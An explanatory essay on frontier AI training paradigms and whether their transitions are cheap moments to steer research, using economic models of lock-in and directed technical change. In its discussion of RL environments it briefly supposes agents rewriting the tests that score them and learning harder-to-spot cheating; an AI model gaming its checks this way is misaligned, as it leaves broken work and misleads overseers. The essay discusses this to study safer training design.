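# Paradigm transitions in frontier AI as opportunities to steer research

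## What is a paradigm transition in frontier AI, and what would steering one mean?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. These systems write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. These companies have changed their main method of making models more capable several times. For some years they mostly trained bigger models on more text. They then moved much of their effort to training models to reason through a problem before answering, and later to training them to act as agents. Such a change may also be an opportunity to steer research. While developers are still settling how to use a new method, a modest grant, a shared norm or a rule might influence which version becomes standard, with less money or effort than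 it would take later.

### The training methods

Pretraining means training a model to predict very large amounts of text or other data. For example, the model might be given the words "she put the kettle on the" and guess the next word. The training procedure compares the guess with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) to make the right word a little more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence that independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been trained to be helpful, so it may well continue a question with another question.

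Developers then refine the base model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score represents human preferences. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. No single answer is correct, but one explanation may be clearer or more complete than another. People therefore compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores the outputs.

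Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check that a computer can run. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and the reward is 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of tests, and the model is rewarded if its program passes them all. During training, the model attempts each of many questions several times, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This is repeated on the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The improvement carries over to questions the model has never seen and to some new subjects, which surprised people in the field.

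Models that have gone through much of this training write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning training immediately gave the wrong answer, a sugar cube. A reasoning model worked through the clues, considered a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean, and settled on the coffee bean. A reader can see which answers the model considered, although the text may not faithfully reflect the computation behind it.

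Agent training is reinforcement learning on tasks of many steps in which the model uses tools. For example, the model might have to fix an online shop's software that charges some customers twice. It has to open the right files, find the fault, change the code and run the program, perhaps over fifty actions, and the reward depends on whether the software works at the end. Somebody has to build an RL environment for this training, which is a simulated workplace with tasks and a scoring rule. Agent training overlaps with RLVR, because the score at the end of a long task is often an automatic check. Lambert's table of published models includes MiMo-V2-Flash, which Xiaomi trained with large-scale agentic reinforcement learning for reasoning and coding together.

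### Paradigms and transitions

Developers keep using earlier methods when they adopt new ones. Current models still go through pretraining, and Lambert stresses that reasoning models still use a great deal of RLHF. A paradigm in frontier AI is therefore the method that most developers treat as the main way to make models more capable, together with its tools, data and measures of success. A paradigm transition is the period in which most developers move their main effort from one such method to another.

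The date a technique was invented is a poor guide to when that happens. Researchers rewarded language models for correct answers in 2022 and 2023, well before reasoning models took off, but according to Lambert those efforts either did not scale or improved mathematics and code while making the models worse at everything else. He calls the later change more a reallocation of training stages than a new kind of reinforcement learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described the same change in a review of 2025 quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. He wrote that RLVR gave so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining".

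The word "paradigm" has associations from the philosophy of science that don't all apply to AI. Thomas Kuhn held that a science grows steadily for long periods, interrupted by revolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes his more controversial claim that theories from either side of a revolution are incommensurable, meaning that they are hard to compare in certain deep ways. The change is less drastic when an AI company moves its chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its engineers can compare the old and new models' scores on the same test, and the new method still includes the old one.

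A closer analogue is the "technological paradigm" of innovation economics. The term goes back to *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982), which explained technical progress by the interaction of technical and economic factors. Each technological paradigm has its own idea of what counts as progress, and that idea includes particular trade-offs. This matters for steering because if progress means a higher score on problems with checkable answers, work on qualities that nobody can check automatically will look like a distraction.

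*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) makes the term more precise by separating techniques, the methods and algorithms for building AI, from artefacts, the conceptions of what sort of thing an AI system is. Reinforcement learning is a technique. An agent is an artefact, and so is a "dialoguer", a system that holds a conversation. The choice of artefact matters for safety. European research on cars in the 1980s and 1990s emphasised driver assistance and communication between vehicles, while later projects set out to build a car that drives itself, which raises much broader safety concerns whatever its algorithm. Technique matters too, because a simple decision tree classifier is far easier to interpret than a deep neural network.

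On this scheme, the move from RLHF to RLVR was mainly a change of technique. The move to agent training changed both the technique and the artefact, because developers began building systems that act as well as converse. Someone who wants to influence the outcome can try to change the artefact, by arguing for systems that advise a human instead of acting alone, or accept agents and try to change the technique, such as how developers score them.

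Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also warn against treating every trend as a paradigm. They reserve the word for trends that become long-term commitments, which are difficult to identify at the start. Their data suggest that safety researchers have tended to wait to see which trends last. The team searched an archive of about 111,000 documents for words that mark each technique, artefact and safety problem. Knowledge representation, the approach behind expert systems, peaked in AI research in the mid-1980s but in safety-related papers only in the early 1990s. Agents showed a similar delay. The team estimated that the typical lag was roughly five years, longer than the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This estimate deserves some caution because only about 1,500 of the documents were research papers that touched on safety, spread over nearly half a century, and a keyword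 search counts passing mentions as well as serious studies.

### Steering is different from slowing down

A default is a design or training choice that developers make unless they have a particular reason not to. Most defaults are minor. In mathematics training, for example, models commonly put the final answer inside a typesetting "box" command so that a simple search pattern can find it, though Lambert lists several other markers that developers use. The choice of marker doesn't affect safety, but other defaults matter more, such as whether a reasoning model does its intermediate work in readable text or in internal states that people can't read.

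Steering means changing which of several workable approaches becomes standard, rather than how fast AI advances. For example, companies would be steering AI if they all kept their pace but agreed to leave the chain of thought in plain language. If they all stopped large training runs for six months and then resumed them with the same method, they would only have slowed it. Steering can also slow AI, because the safer approach may carry a safety tax, which is the capability, money or time a developer gives up by choosing it. A steering window is a period in which a given change of direction is much easier to make than it will be later.

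Steering is related to an older and broader idea, "differential technological development", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* in 2002. It means trying to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, so he focused on how fast technologies develop and in what order they arrive.

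In *Differential technology development*, Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors later turned the idea into a principle for governments and other innovators. Their model case was low-emission technologies, which societies promoted ahead of others because they could replace something more harmful. Both versions of the idea concern the relative timing of whole technologies. Steering a paradigm transition is narrower because it concerns the choice between ways of building the same technology, when that technology is coming anyway.

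### Four conditions

The claim that transitions are cheap moments to steer holds only if all of the following are true:

1. More than one approach is workable.
2. A push costs less during the transition than after it.
3. The resulting default lasts.
4. The person pushing knows which direction is better.

Suppose a foundation pays for a free library of RL environments in which the model cannot alter the tests that score it. The foundation worries that an agent that can edit files might earn its reward by rewriting the tests and leave the program broken. If sealing off the tests makes training so slow that no company can use the library and stay competitive, then only one approach was ever workable, and the library will go unused. If companies can switch to different environments in an afternoon, and will still be able to in five years, the foundation could have waited to learn more. If companies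 adopt the library but stop using RL environments altogether when the next method arrives, the grant will have improved practice for a year or two, which may or may not have been worth the money. And if models trained against sealed tests learn to cheat in ways that are harder to spot, the foundation will have made a worse practice standard, and will have done more harm the more widely the library was adopted.

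Because the claim needs all four conditions, moderate doubt about each leaves serious doubt about the whole. Somebody who gave each condition a 70 per cent chance and treated them as independent would give the claim about 24 per cent. But the conditions are not really independent. Whatever makes a default hard to leave after the transition, such as tools and data that fit nothing else, also helps it to last, a connection economists study as path dependence and lock-in. Knowledge, however, may be lacking when steering is easiest, because people then have the least experience with the method.

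### Who could do the pushing

Bostrom remarked that how much "we" can affect the course of technology depends on who "we" refers to. There are three ways to steer research in a transition, and different people control them.

Philanthropic foundations, government science agencies and, on a far larger scale, the companies and their investors control funding. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A modest outside grant therefore cannot pay for a competing frontier model, but it can pay for supporting tools, test problems, environments, early experiments and the salaries of people who study a method before it becomes popular.

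AI researchers and companies set their own norms, such as publication habits, shared benchmarks and promises between firms about what they will not train a model to do. A norm can spread quickly when few parties need to agree, but any of them can abandon it. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, increases the number of parties, because it has let some researchers produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so the smaller models may also pick up behavior that leading developers build into theirs.

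The third lever is regulation, which legislatures and regulatory agencies control, and how well it works depends on the paradigm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that pretraining is especially sensitive to policies on access to computing power and data. Human data labelling is more sensitive to labour costs and rules on cross-border contracts. A law written for one stage of training can become much less effective when developers shift their effort to another. Regulators may also be slow to notice the shift, because companies publish little about how they develop their most advanced models, especially those they use only internally.

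## Why could a small early push decide which method becomes standard?

Changing direction may be easier during a transition than after it because people often make a technology better by using it. A programming language with many users has more libraries, more textbooks and more people to hire. If two languages start out equal and one happens to pick up a few extra users, it becomes slightly more attractive to the next person choosing. The lead can grow until nobody picks the other language. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and it is the main theoretical reason to think that a modest early push could matter a great deal.

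### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this idea into a simple mathematical model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He later published the model as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He began with an island where many people get their first cars at about the same time. Nobody minds which side of the road they drive on, as long as everybody else drives on the same side. Eventually they will all drive on one side, and something as trivial as a dog running into the road may decide which.

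In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must make an immediate and permanent choice. Each adopter is equally likely to be an R type, who naturally prefers A, or an S type, who naturally prefers B. Both types also benefit more from a technology the more people have already adopted it. An outside observer knows all of this but not the order in which the two types will arrive. That order represents the accidents of history, which Arthur called "small events".

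At first everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead over B follows a random walk, going up or down by one with each arrival as if by coin toss. If A happens to get far enough ahead, its popularity outweighs the S types' preference for B, and they start choosing A as well. From then on every arrival adds to A's lead. The same can happen with B. The two thresholds are absorbing barriers, because the walk can't come back once it has reached one. Arthur showed that it is certain to reach one eventually, so the observer can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

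A small early push can decide which method becomes standard only if returns increase with adoption, meaning that a method becomes more attractive as more people use it. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When two competing technologies both have diminishing returns, whichever is ahead becomes less attractive, so the effect of an early push fades and the market settles at an even split.

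### What a push costs early and late

Suppose each adopter values their favourite technology at 1.0 and the other at 0.8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.01 to a technology's value. An S type, who favours B, is then indifferent when A leads by 20 adopters. If ties go to the leader, the barrier is a lead of 20 for either technology.

A's chance of winning is 0 when B leads by 20 and 1 when A leads by 20. In between, the next arrival is equally likely to move the lead either way, so the chance at any point is the average of the chances one step to either side. The chance therefore rises in a straight line as A's lead grows. If A's lead is d, its chance of winning is (d + 20)/40, which is 50 per cent at the start, when d is 0.

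Suppose a sponsor wants A to win and promises to compensate any of the first four arrivals who would rather have B. A then leads by four, and its chance of winning rises to 24/40, or 60 per cent. Paying each of the four a flat 0.2 would cost 0.8. Paying each person only what they need would cost at most 0.74, because A becomes slightly more attractive with each adoption. On average only two of the four will need payment, so the expected cost is 0.37. The sponsor could guarantee that A wins by making the same promise to the first 20 arrivals, at an expected cost of 1.05.

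If nobody intervenes, the contest stays open for 400 arrivals on average. Suppose B wins, and A's sponsor steps in only when B leads by 40. By then even R types prefer B, by 0.2, and S types prefer it by 0.6. The sponsor has to pay every arrival to choose A, or B's lead will start growing again. If half the arrivals are of each type, cutting the lead to 20 costs about 6.1 units, and that only brings B back to the barrier, where A's chance of winning is still zero. Levelling the contest costs another 3.05 units, and making A certain to win costs 1.05 more. Once B has passed the barrier, every arrival adds to its lead, so the lead grows from 40 to 120 in only 80 more arrivals.

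| When the sponsor starts | Cost of cutting B's lead to 20 | Cost of a level contest | Cost of certain victory for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has adopted | none | none | 1.05 |
| B leads by 40 | 6.10 | 9.15 | 10.20 |
| B leads by 120 | 70.50 | 73.55 | 74.60 |

The same result costs about ten times as much when B leads by 40 and about 70 times as much when it leads by 120. The cost rises so steeply because the sponsor has to win over more people and pay each of them more. These are expected costs, assuming that the sponsor can tell the two types apart, that nobody is paying people to choose B, and that a paid adopter does as much for a technology as a willing one.

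A push takes even less when the preferred option is already ahead. If A leads by 16, its chance of becoming the standard is 90 per cent, and gaining the four more adopters needed to lock it in takes about 0.05 units. Arthur thought a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process towards it at the outset, and that this works especially well when events are already close to locking in that choice. He was less hopeful about rescuing an option that had fallen behind, because a small subsidy would do nothing and a large one would drive out the leader.

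He also saw that it is difficult to choose which technology to favour, because its eventual value may be hard to predict and exploring many unfamiliar technologies is expensive. A government could pay some people to try promising options that are unpopular, but it might easily back the wrong ones.

### When a small push is too small

The example favours the sponsor because it assumes the two types are equally common. Suppose instead that 55 per cent of arrivals naturally prefer B. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for this case, and with the other figures above unchanged, A's chance at the start falls from 50 per cent to 1.8 per cent. Paying the first four arrivals raises it only to 4 per cent. The sponsor would have to build a lead of about 17 to give A an even chance.

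In AI, a safer approach that carries a safety tax will usually be the less popular one. If most developers prefer to avoid the tax, a few early converts will probably not be enough to make the approach standard. A larger push may still take few resources if it comes early, but it risks failing if it stops halfway. Guaranteeing from the start that the approach wins takes about 1.16 units in the 55 per cent case, hardly more than before.

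The increasing returns also have to continue. Arthur noted that if both technologies stop improving with use, they may share the market. Similarly, Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, ran a computer simulation in which adopters' preferences varied continuously, and found that lock-in did not last when they switched off the increasing returns. A grant that helps a method become popular may therefore achieve little if the method doesn't keep improving as more people use it.

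### Path dependence and lock-in

The economic historian Paul David defined a random process as path dependent if its long-run distribution of outcomes evolves as a consequence of its own history (David, 2000, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*). The random walk in Arthur's model is path dependent because the order of the first few hundred arrivals can permanently decide the result. This isn't true of the same walk with diminishing returns, where every order leads to an even split.

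A path-dependent outcome need not be bad. Driving on the left is path dependent and works well. David used "lock-in" just as neutrally, for a system that has entered a stable state and can't leave it without an outside shock. That state may be the best available, as good as the others, or one that everybody would have preferred to avoid. People usually stay in it because it is hard to switch together. Each would be happier with the alternative if all the others switched, but nobody gains by switching alone.

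David's earlier work listed three conditions that produce this kind of persistence, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert illustrates them with railways. First, the parts of the system have to fit each other, as wheels have to fit the track. Second, users gain from sharing a standard, because trains can then run onto neighbouring lines. Third, the investments are expensive to undo. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge.

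David gave microwave transmission as an example of an outside shock. From the 1950s, it undermined the regulatory regime of the American telephone industry and opened the way for a different market structure. A paradigm transition in AI might be a similar shock, because it makes some old tools and skills less valuable and, for a while, gives developers less reason to stick with what they were doing.

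### Light-water reactors

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows down the neutrons. Other designs use heavy water, or a gas with graphite. Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), used the history of these designs to illustrate Arthur's theory. Light water came to dominate the market despite its reputation as the inferior technology. Cowan attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for its submarines.

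Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how the Navy's light water design came to be used in civilian power plants. President Eisenhower wanted to put nuclear energy to civilian use, and the fastest way was to have Admiral Hyman Rickover's team, which built the Navy's reactors, adapt a naval design. Work began within months at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the plant was running less than four years later. Commercial firms then built on the Navy's design. Each new plant added to the experience with light water reactors, which made them the sensible choice for the next customer.

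The Navy was choosing an engine for ships, and the qualities that make a good ship engine, such as compactness, aren't the ones that matter most in a power station. This fits the idea of historical accident in David's *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). The decisive choice can be rational and even predictable, as long as whoever made it gave little weight to the consequences that concern people later. An AI company would be doing something similar if it picked a training method because it raises scores on coding tests, and that choice settled how easily people can oversee the resulting models.

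The case supports the idea that early choices last, but it is weaker evidence that a small push can decide them, because the Navy's programme was large and well funded. It is also hard to know how good the alternatives would have been, because nobody developed them as far. Arthur warned about this problem when he discussed steam cars, which lost to petrol cars at the end of the nineteenth century. If a technology improves with use, the winner will look superior by the time anyone compares it with the alternatives.

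### Is avoidable lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that costly, avoidable lock-in hardly ever happens. In Puffert's account of the dispute, they accepted that history influences which products people use, but argued that if people can see that one option is better and have some way to coordinate, somebody stands to profit from getting everyone to switch to it.

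Liebowitz and Margolis's reply to one of Arthur's examples shows how this would work. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each adopter compares the current values and picks A, although after 90 adoptions B would be worth 31 and A only 19. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With these numbers, it would have to give the first 20 customers discounts totaling about 63 units. After 90 sales, B would be worth 21 units more than an unused A, so the company could recover the full amount from three more customers.

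Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees. The first does no harm. In the second, people regret the outcome, but they couldn't have foreseen it or couldn't have changed it at a reasonable cost. The third is a mistake that people could have corrected at a profit but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis thought that only this third kind would count as a market failure, and that nobody had found a convincing example of it.

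Much of the argument has been about the QWERTY keyboard, which David presented as a case of lock-in. Its designer arranged the letters partly to stop the keys jamming on a machine that soon went out of use. Typing schools happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines, and typists then had more reason to learn the layout. The Dvorak keyboard arrived in the 1930s, too late to displace QWERTY. Arthur repeated a report that Dvorak was 35 per cent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. According to Puffert, however, they never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won, which depended on the typing schools. Their evidence makes it doubtful that QWERTY has done much harm, but it doesn't show that QWERTY won on its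 merits.

David replied that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined the problem in a way that ruled it out. If everybody could gain by leaving a bad standard, even after all the expense and effort of switching, rational people would soon leave. It is more useful to ask whether they would have been better off choosing differently at the start, because the early choice may itself have made switching difficult. Choosing well at the beginning can also be much easier than organising a collective move later, when thousands of people have built their work around the standard.

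He added that people rarely leave a bad standard alone. They usually patch it, which hides its cost. His best example is the millennium bug, a software flaw that arose because programmers had stored years as two digits. David cited an estimate of $300 billion for fixing the resulting problems before 2000. By then the repairs were worth paying for, but choosing a different format at the start might have cost almost nothing. He also argued that the burden of proof should not fall only on those who suspect a bad outcome. When there are increasing returns, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the market has picked the best option.

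Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right about many ordinary products. But their remedy needs an owner who can charge for the better technology, which is a serious limitation when the advantage is safety. Suppose one way of training agents makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a model is misbehaving. Most of the benefit goes to people who aren't the developer's customers, so no company could recover the cost of early discounts by charging them later. An outside funder might have to subsidize early adoption instead, as the owner of B does in the commercial case. The funder would still need the foresight that Liebowitz and Margolis assume, and in a new field of research that may be harder to supply than money.

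### Increasing returns in AI research

AI research has several plausible sources of increasing returns, of which software is the most obvious. When many teams use the same training library, they find its faults and add features, so the next team can begin work in days instead of months. Hardware can have a similar effect. Chip designers optimise for the calculations that developers run most, which makes those calculations cheaper and gives developers a reason to keep using them.

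Researchers also build up skills specific to a method, such as knowing which settings make a training run collapse and what the early signs look like. Students learn whatever they expect to be hired for. A benchmark gives people a shared target and a quick way to show progress, so a method that does well on the popular benchmarks attracts more work. Data accumulates too. An RL environment that a company has paid for can also train its next model, and a library of public environments becomes more useful as people add to it.

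Not all of this would lock the field into one approach. A faster chip may help two competing methods equally and so not affect the choice between them. The lock-in depends on how much of the software, skill and data would be useless after a switch. For example, most chips and many of the mathematics problems would probably work both for reasoning in readable text and for reasoning in internal states. Tools that search the written reasoning for signs of cheating would work only with readable text, so a developer that relied on them would have a reason to keep the text readable.

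It also matters who benefits from each adoption. In Arthur's model, each adoption improves the technology for later adopters, and he assumed that the technologies were open to all, explicitly excluding trade secrets. Much of what a frontier company learns about a training method stays inside the company. That gives the company a reason to keep using the method, but it does little to attract others. Shared standards are more likely to come from things that circulate, such as open software, published results, public benchmarks and staff who change jobs. An outside funder could also afford to support these. We would need to look at the history of machine learning to tell whether such effects have been strong enough to decide its course.

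### A market with very few adopters

The model fits AI worst in its assumptions about adopters. It assumes an endless series of small adopters who each choose once, can't wait and never consider what others will do next, whereas frontier AI has a handful of very large developers. If each developer counted for as much as ten of the adopters in the worked example, winning over the first would raise an option's chance from 50 to 75 per cent, and winning over the second would settle the contest. That is a strong argument for reaching developers early, but convincing a company that large would take more than a small push. A grant that would change a university laboratory's habits may have no effect on it.

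Large developers can also change methods, since they choose again with each generation of models and can afford to rewrite their software and retrain their staff. If one of them finds a method that gives much more capability for the same money, it won't need to wait for the rest of the industry to switch. Frontier AI has changed its main method several times, which is good evidence that no paradigm so far has locked developers in for long. Lock-in is more plausible for particular defaults, where switching would bring a developer little benefit and plenty of inconvenience.

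Having few developers also makes coordination easier, since five companies can agree on a change more easily than the world's typists could. A late change of direction might therefore be much easier than the table suggests if the companies want it, which weakens the case for hurrying. Having few developers helps less when they are rivals and the better option would slow down whichever company adopted it first.

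Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. If every developer believes the others will soon adopt a method, each has a reason to start building tools and hiring for it now, and the belief may come true even if there was little evidence for it at first. A public commitment from one leading company might influence the others more than a subsidy would, because it changes what they expect.

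## When is a temporary intervention enough?

In Arthur's model, a technology improves because people adopt it. Technologies also improve because researchers work on them, and directed technical change is the economic theory of how researchers choose which ones to work on. If enough researchers move to a new approach, later researchers may choose it for their own reasons, and whoever paid for the move can stop paying.

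Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out for clean and dirty technologies when a temporary intervention is enough. Their model isn't about AI, so anything it implies for AI methods is an inference.

### How scientists choose

The model economy makes its final product from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as wind power and coal power. Workers produce both inputs with machines, but only the dirty input harms the environment. In each period, every scientist chooses to work on either clean or dirty machines. A scientist who succeeds improves one machine by a fixed percentage and earns that machine's profit for one period. Improvements build on earlier ones, so the same percentage adds more to an advanced machine than to a primitive one.

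Scientists go where they expect the higher profit, which depends on this ratio:

Π_c/Π_d = (η_c/η_d) × (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

The subscripts c and d stand for clean and dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, η is the chance that the research succeeds, p is the price of the input, L is the number of workers producing it, and A is the average quality of its machines at the end of the previous period. α, between 0 and 1, measures how much machines contribute to production compared with workers. Acemoglu and colleagues set it to one third in their calculations. If the whole ratio is above 1, clean research pays better.

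The quality term draws scientists to the more advanced technology because there is more to build on. Prices draw them to the less advanced one, because the input with the worse machines is scarcer and more expensive. The number of workers represents the size of the market for a new machine.

The balance between these forces depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is 3, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of clean energy cuts its relative use by about 3 per cent. When ε is above 1, the more advanced technology has the larger market and attracts the research, which puts it further ahead. If the dirty technology starts far enough ahead, every scientist works on it indefinitely, and pollution grows until it causes an environmental disaster.

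### Closing a gap of one half

Suppose the clean technology is half as advanced as the dirty one, research on either is equally likely to succeed, and progress in any one period is small. The lower quality halves the profit from clean research, but the higher price of clean energy doubles it. These effects cancel out, so the relative profit depends only on the size of each sector's market. With ε at 3, the clean sector has about 40 workers for every 100 in the dirty sector, so clean research is about 40 per cent as profitable. With ε at 10, it has fewer than two workers for every 100, so clean research is less than 2 per cent as profitable.

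A government can attract scientists by subsidising the profits from clean research. In this example, the profit ratio simplifies to (A_c/A_d)^((1−α)(ε−1)), and the subsidy must raise it to 1. The table shows the subsidy needed if the clean technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate Acemoglu and colleagues used, while the dirty one does not improve.

| Years since the subsidy began | Clean technology's level relative to dirty | Subsidy needed if ε = 3 | Subsidy needed if ε = 10 |
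|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 152% | 6,300% |
| 9 | 60% | 98% | 2,043% |
| 17 | 70% | 61% | 750% |
| 24 | 80% | 35% | 281% |
| 30 | 90% | 15% | 88% |
| 35 | 100% | none | none |

After 35 years, clean research pays as well as dirty research. Any further progress makes it more attractive, so the government can stop paying.

The temporary intervention has to be substantial. With ε at 3, even an initial subsidy of 100 per cent would leave clean research paying only 79 per cent as much as dirty research. Every scientist in the model makes the same comparison, so none would switch to clean research. Real researchers have different skills and interests, so a few probably would switch, but perhaps not enough to close the gap.

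The figures for ε = 10 are so high because hardly anyone buys the worse of two close substitutes. At half its rival's level, the clean technology would supply only about 1 per cent of the two inputs, compared with 20 per cent when ε is 3. To supply 20 per cent when ε is 10, it would already have to be 81 per cent as advanced as its rival, and from there it could catch up in about ten years. This is why, when Acemoglu and colleagues fitted the model to actual energy production, they found that the best subsidy was lower and shorter when ε was 10 than when it was 3.

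### When the policy has to be permanent

Moving all the scientists to clean technology doesn't always prevent the harm. Acemoglu and colleagues class the inputs as strong substitutes if ε is at least 1.5, when α is one third. In that case, production moves to the clean sector as clean technology improves, and dirty production stops growing. A temporary subsidy can then avert the disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition.

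With ε between 1 and 1.5, the inputs are weak substitutes. Better clean technology makes the economy richer, which increases use of the dirty input as well. If ε is 1.25 and clean technology improves by 2 per cent a year, dirty production keeps growing by about 0.3 per cent a year even after all the scientists have switched to clean technology. Some permanent restraint, such as a tax on the dirty input, is then necessary.

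If ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, so the economy needs both. Scientists then work on whichever technology is behind, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on their choice. Long-run growth requires more of the dirty input, so the only way to prevent the disaster is to stop that growth.

The paper also considers a case with only one kind of machine, which scientists can make either more productive or less polluting. Subsidies for reducing pollution still work, but they have to be permanent, and they slow long-run growth by taking scientists away from productivity research. A cleaner version of the old machine doesn't replace it, so scientists have no reason to keep working on reducing pollution once the subsidies end.

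### The cost of delay

If the government in the example waits ten years, the clean technology falls from 50 to 41 per cent of the dirty one's level. If ε is 3, the subsidy then has to start at 228 per cent instead of 152 per cent, and last about 45 years instead of 35.

The ten-year delay also prolongs the slow growth that follows the switch to clean research. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this as the time the economy would need, after the switch, to grow as much as it would have grown in one more period of dirty research. With one-year periods, the delay raises that time from three years to four when ε is 3, and from 19 years to 28 when ε is 10. When the inputs are close substitutes, improving the one that hardly anybody uses adds little to total output.

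In the paper's calculations, which include environmental damage, a ten-year delay could be as costly as losing 8.5 per cent of consumption in every period. That figure assumes ε is 10 and the discount rate is 0.1 per cent a year, which gives future people almost the same weight as present ones. But with ε at 3 and a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the best policy doesn't move research to clean technology until around year 50. So acting at once isn't always worth the cost, even though delay always widens the gap in this model.

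### Evidence from car patents

Cars are a good test because electric and petrol vehicles can do much the same job. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) uses the patents of 3,412 companies and individuals from 1986 to 2005. It counts patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, it includes only those patented in Europe, Japan and the United States. The full data set contains 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents.

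The team used fuel prices, including tax, as a proxy for a carbon tax. Prices changed differently from country to country, largely because of taxes. The team judged which countries mattered to each company by where the company had sought patents before 1986. They could then compare companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

A 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. Companies also tended to continue with what they already knew. A 10 per cent larger stock of past dirty patents was associated with about 5.6 per cent more new dirty patents, but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. A company also filed about 2.7 per cent more clean patents if there was 10 per cent more clean knowledge from other companies in the countries where its inventors worked.

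Aghion and colleagues then simulated the years up to 2030. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, clean knowledge did not catch up with dirty knowledge until well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent price rise brought this forward to 2020, but with a 10 per cent rise it still happened after 2030. The 40 per cent rise had much less effect when simulated companies could not build on new patents. Path dependence therefore holds clean research back at first, but strengthens a large enough intervention once it begins to work.

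This is good evidence that prices and past work influence the direction of research, although the team found no clear effect of fuel prices on clean patents with one of its three main statistical methods. It is weaker evidence that a temporary policy is enough, because the simulated price rises were all permanent.

Government research subsidies, the policy closest to a grant, had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with more "grey" patents, which cover ways to make petrol engines more efficient, and Aghion and colleagues point out that most of the money was meant for energy efficiency. Similarly, a funder who pays to make a standard AI method safer may get a safer version of that method without bringing a replacement closer.

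The model also leaves out much of what keeps people using an old technology. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026), a study of AI's electricity supply, asks why dependence on carbon has lasted if policy can redirect innovation, and cites work that attributes this dependence to infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investments. A subsidy that changes what scientists study may do little to change these.

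### Is safer AI a substitute or an addition?

To apply the model to AI, we first need to know whether a safer approach replaces the standard one or adds something to it. Reasoning in readable text and reasoning in internal states are plausible substitutes, because an AI system could do its intermediate work in either. If readable reasoning fell behind, a temporary research subsidy might make it competitive again, and developers would then keep improving it for commercial reasons. The two are probably close substitutes, since customers mostly care about the answer. A small disadvantage could therefore lead most users to abandon readable reasoning, and the subsidy would have to be large to prevent this.

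Sealing off the tests in an RL environment supplements the standard training method but can't replace it, because it doesn't train an agent by itself. This resembles the case with one kind of machine, where support for the cleaner version has to be permanent.

Two recent economic models treat safety in this second way. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), safety research, capability research and customers share one supply of computing power. Any increase in safety's share comes from the other two, and in one calculation, halving capability research delays completion by 4.1 months. Safety research uses computing power for as long as it continues, so a developer that cares only about speed would move that power back to capability research when outside support ends.

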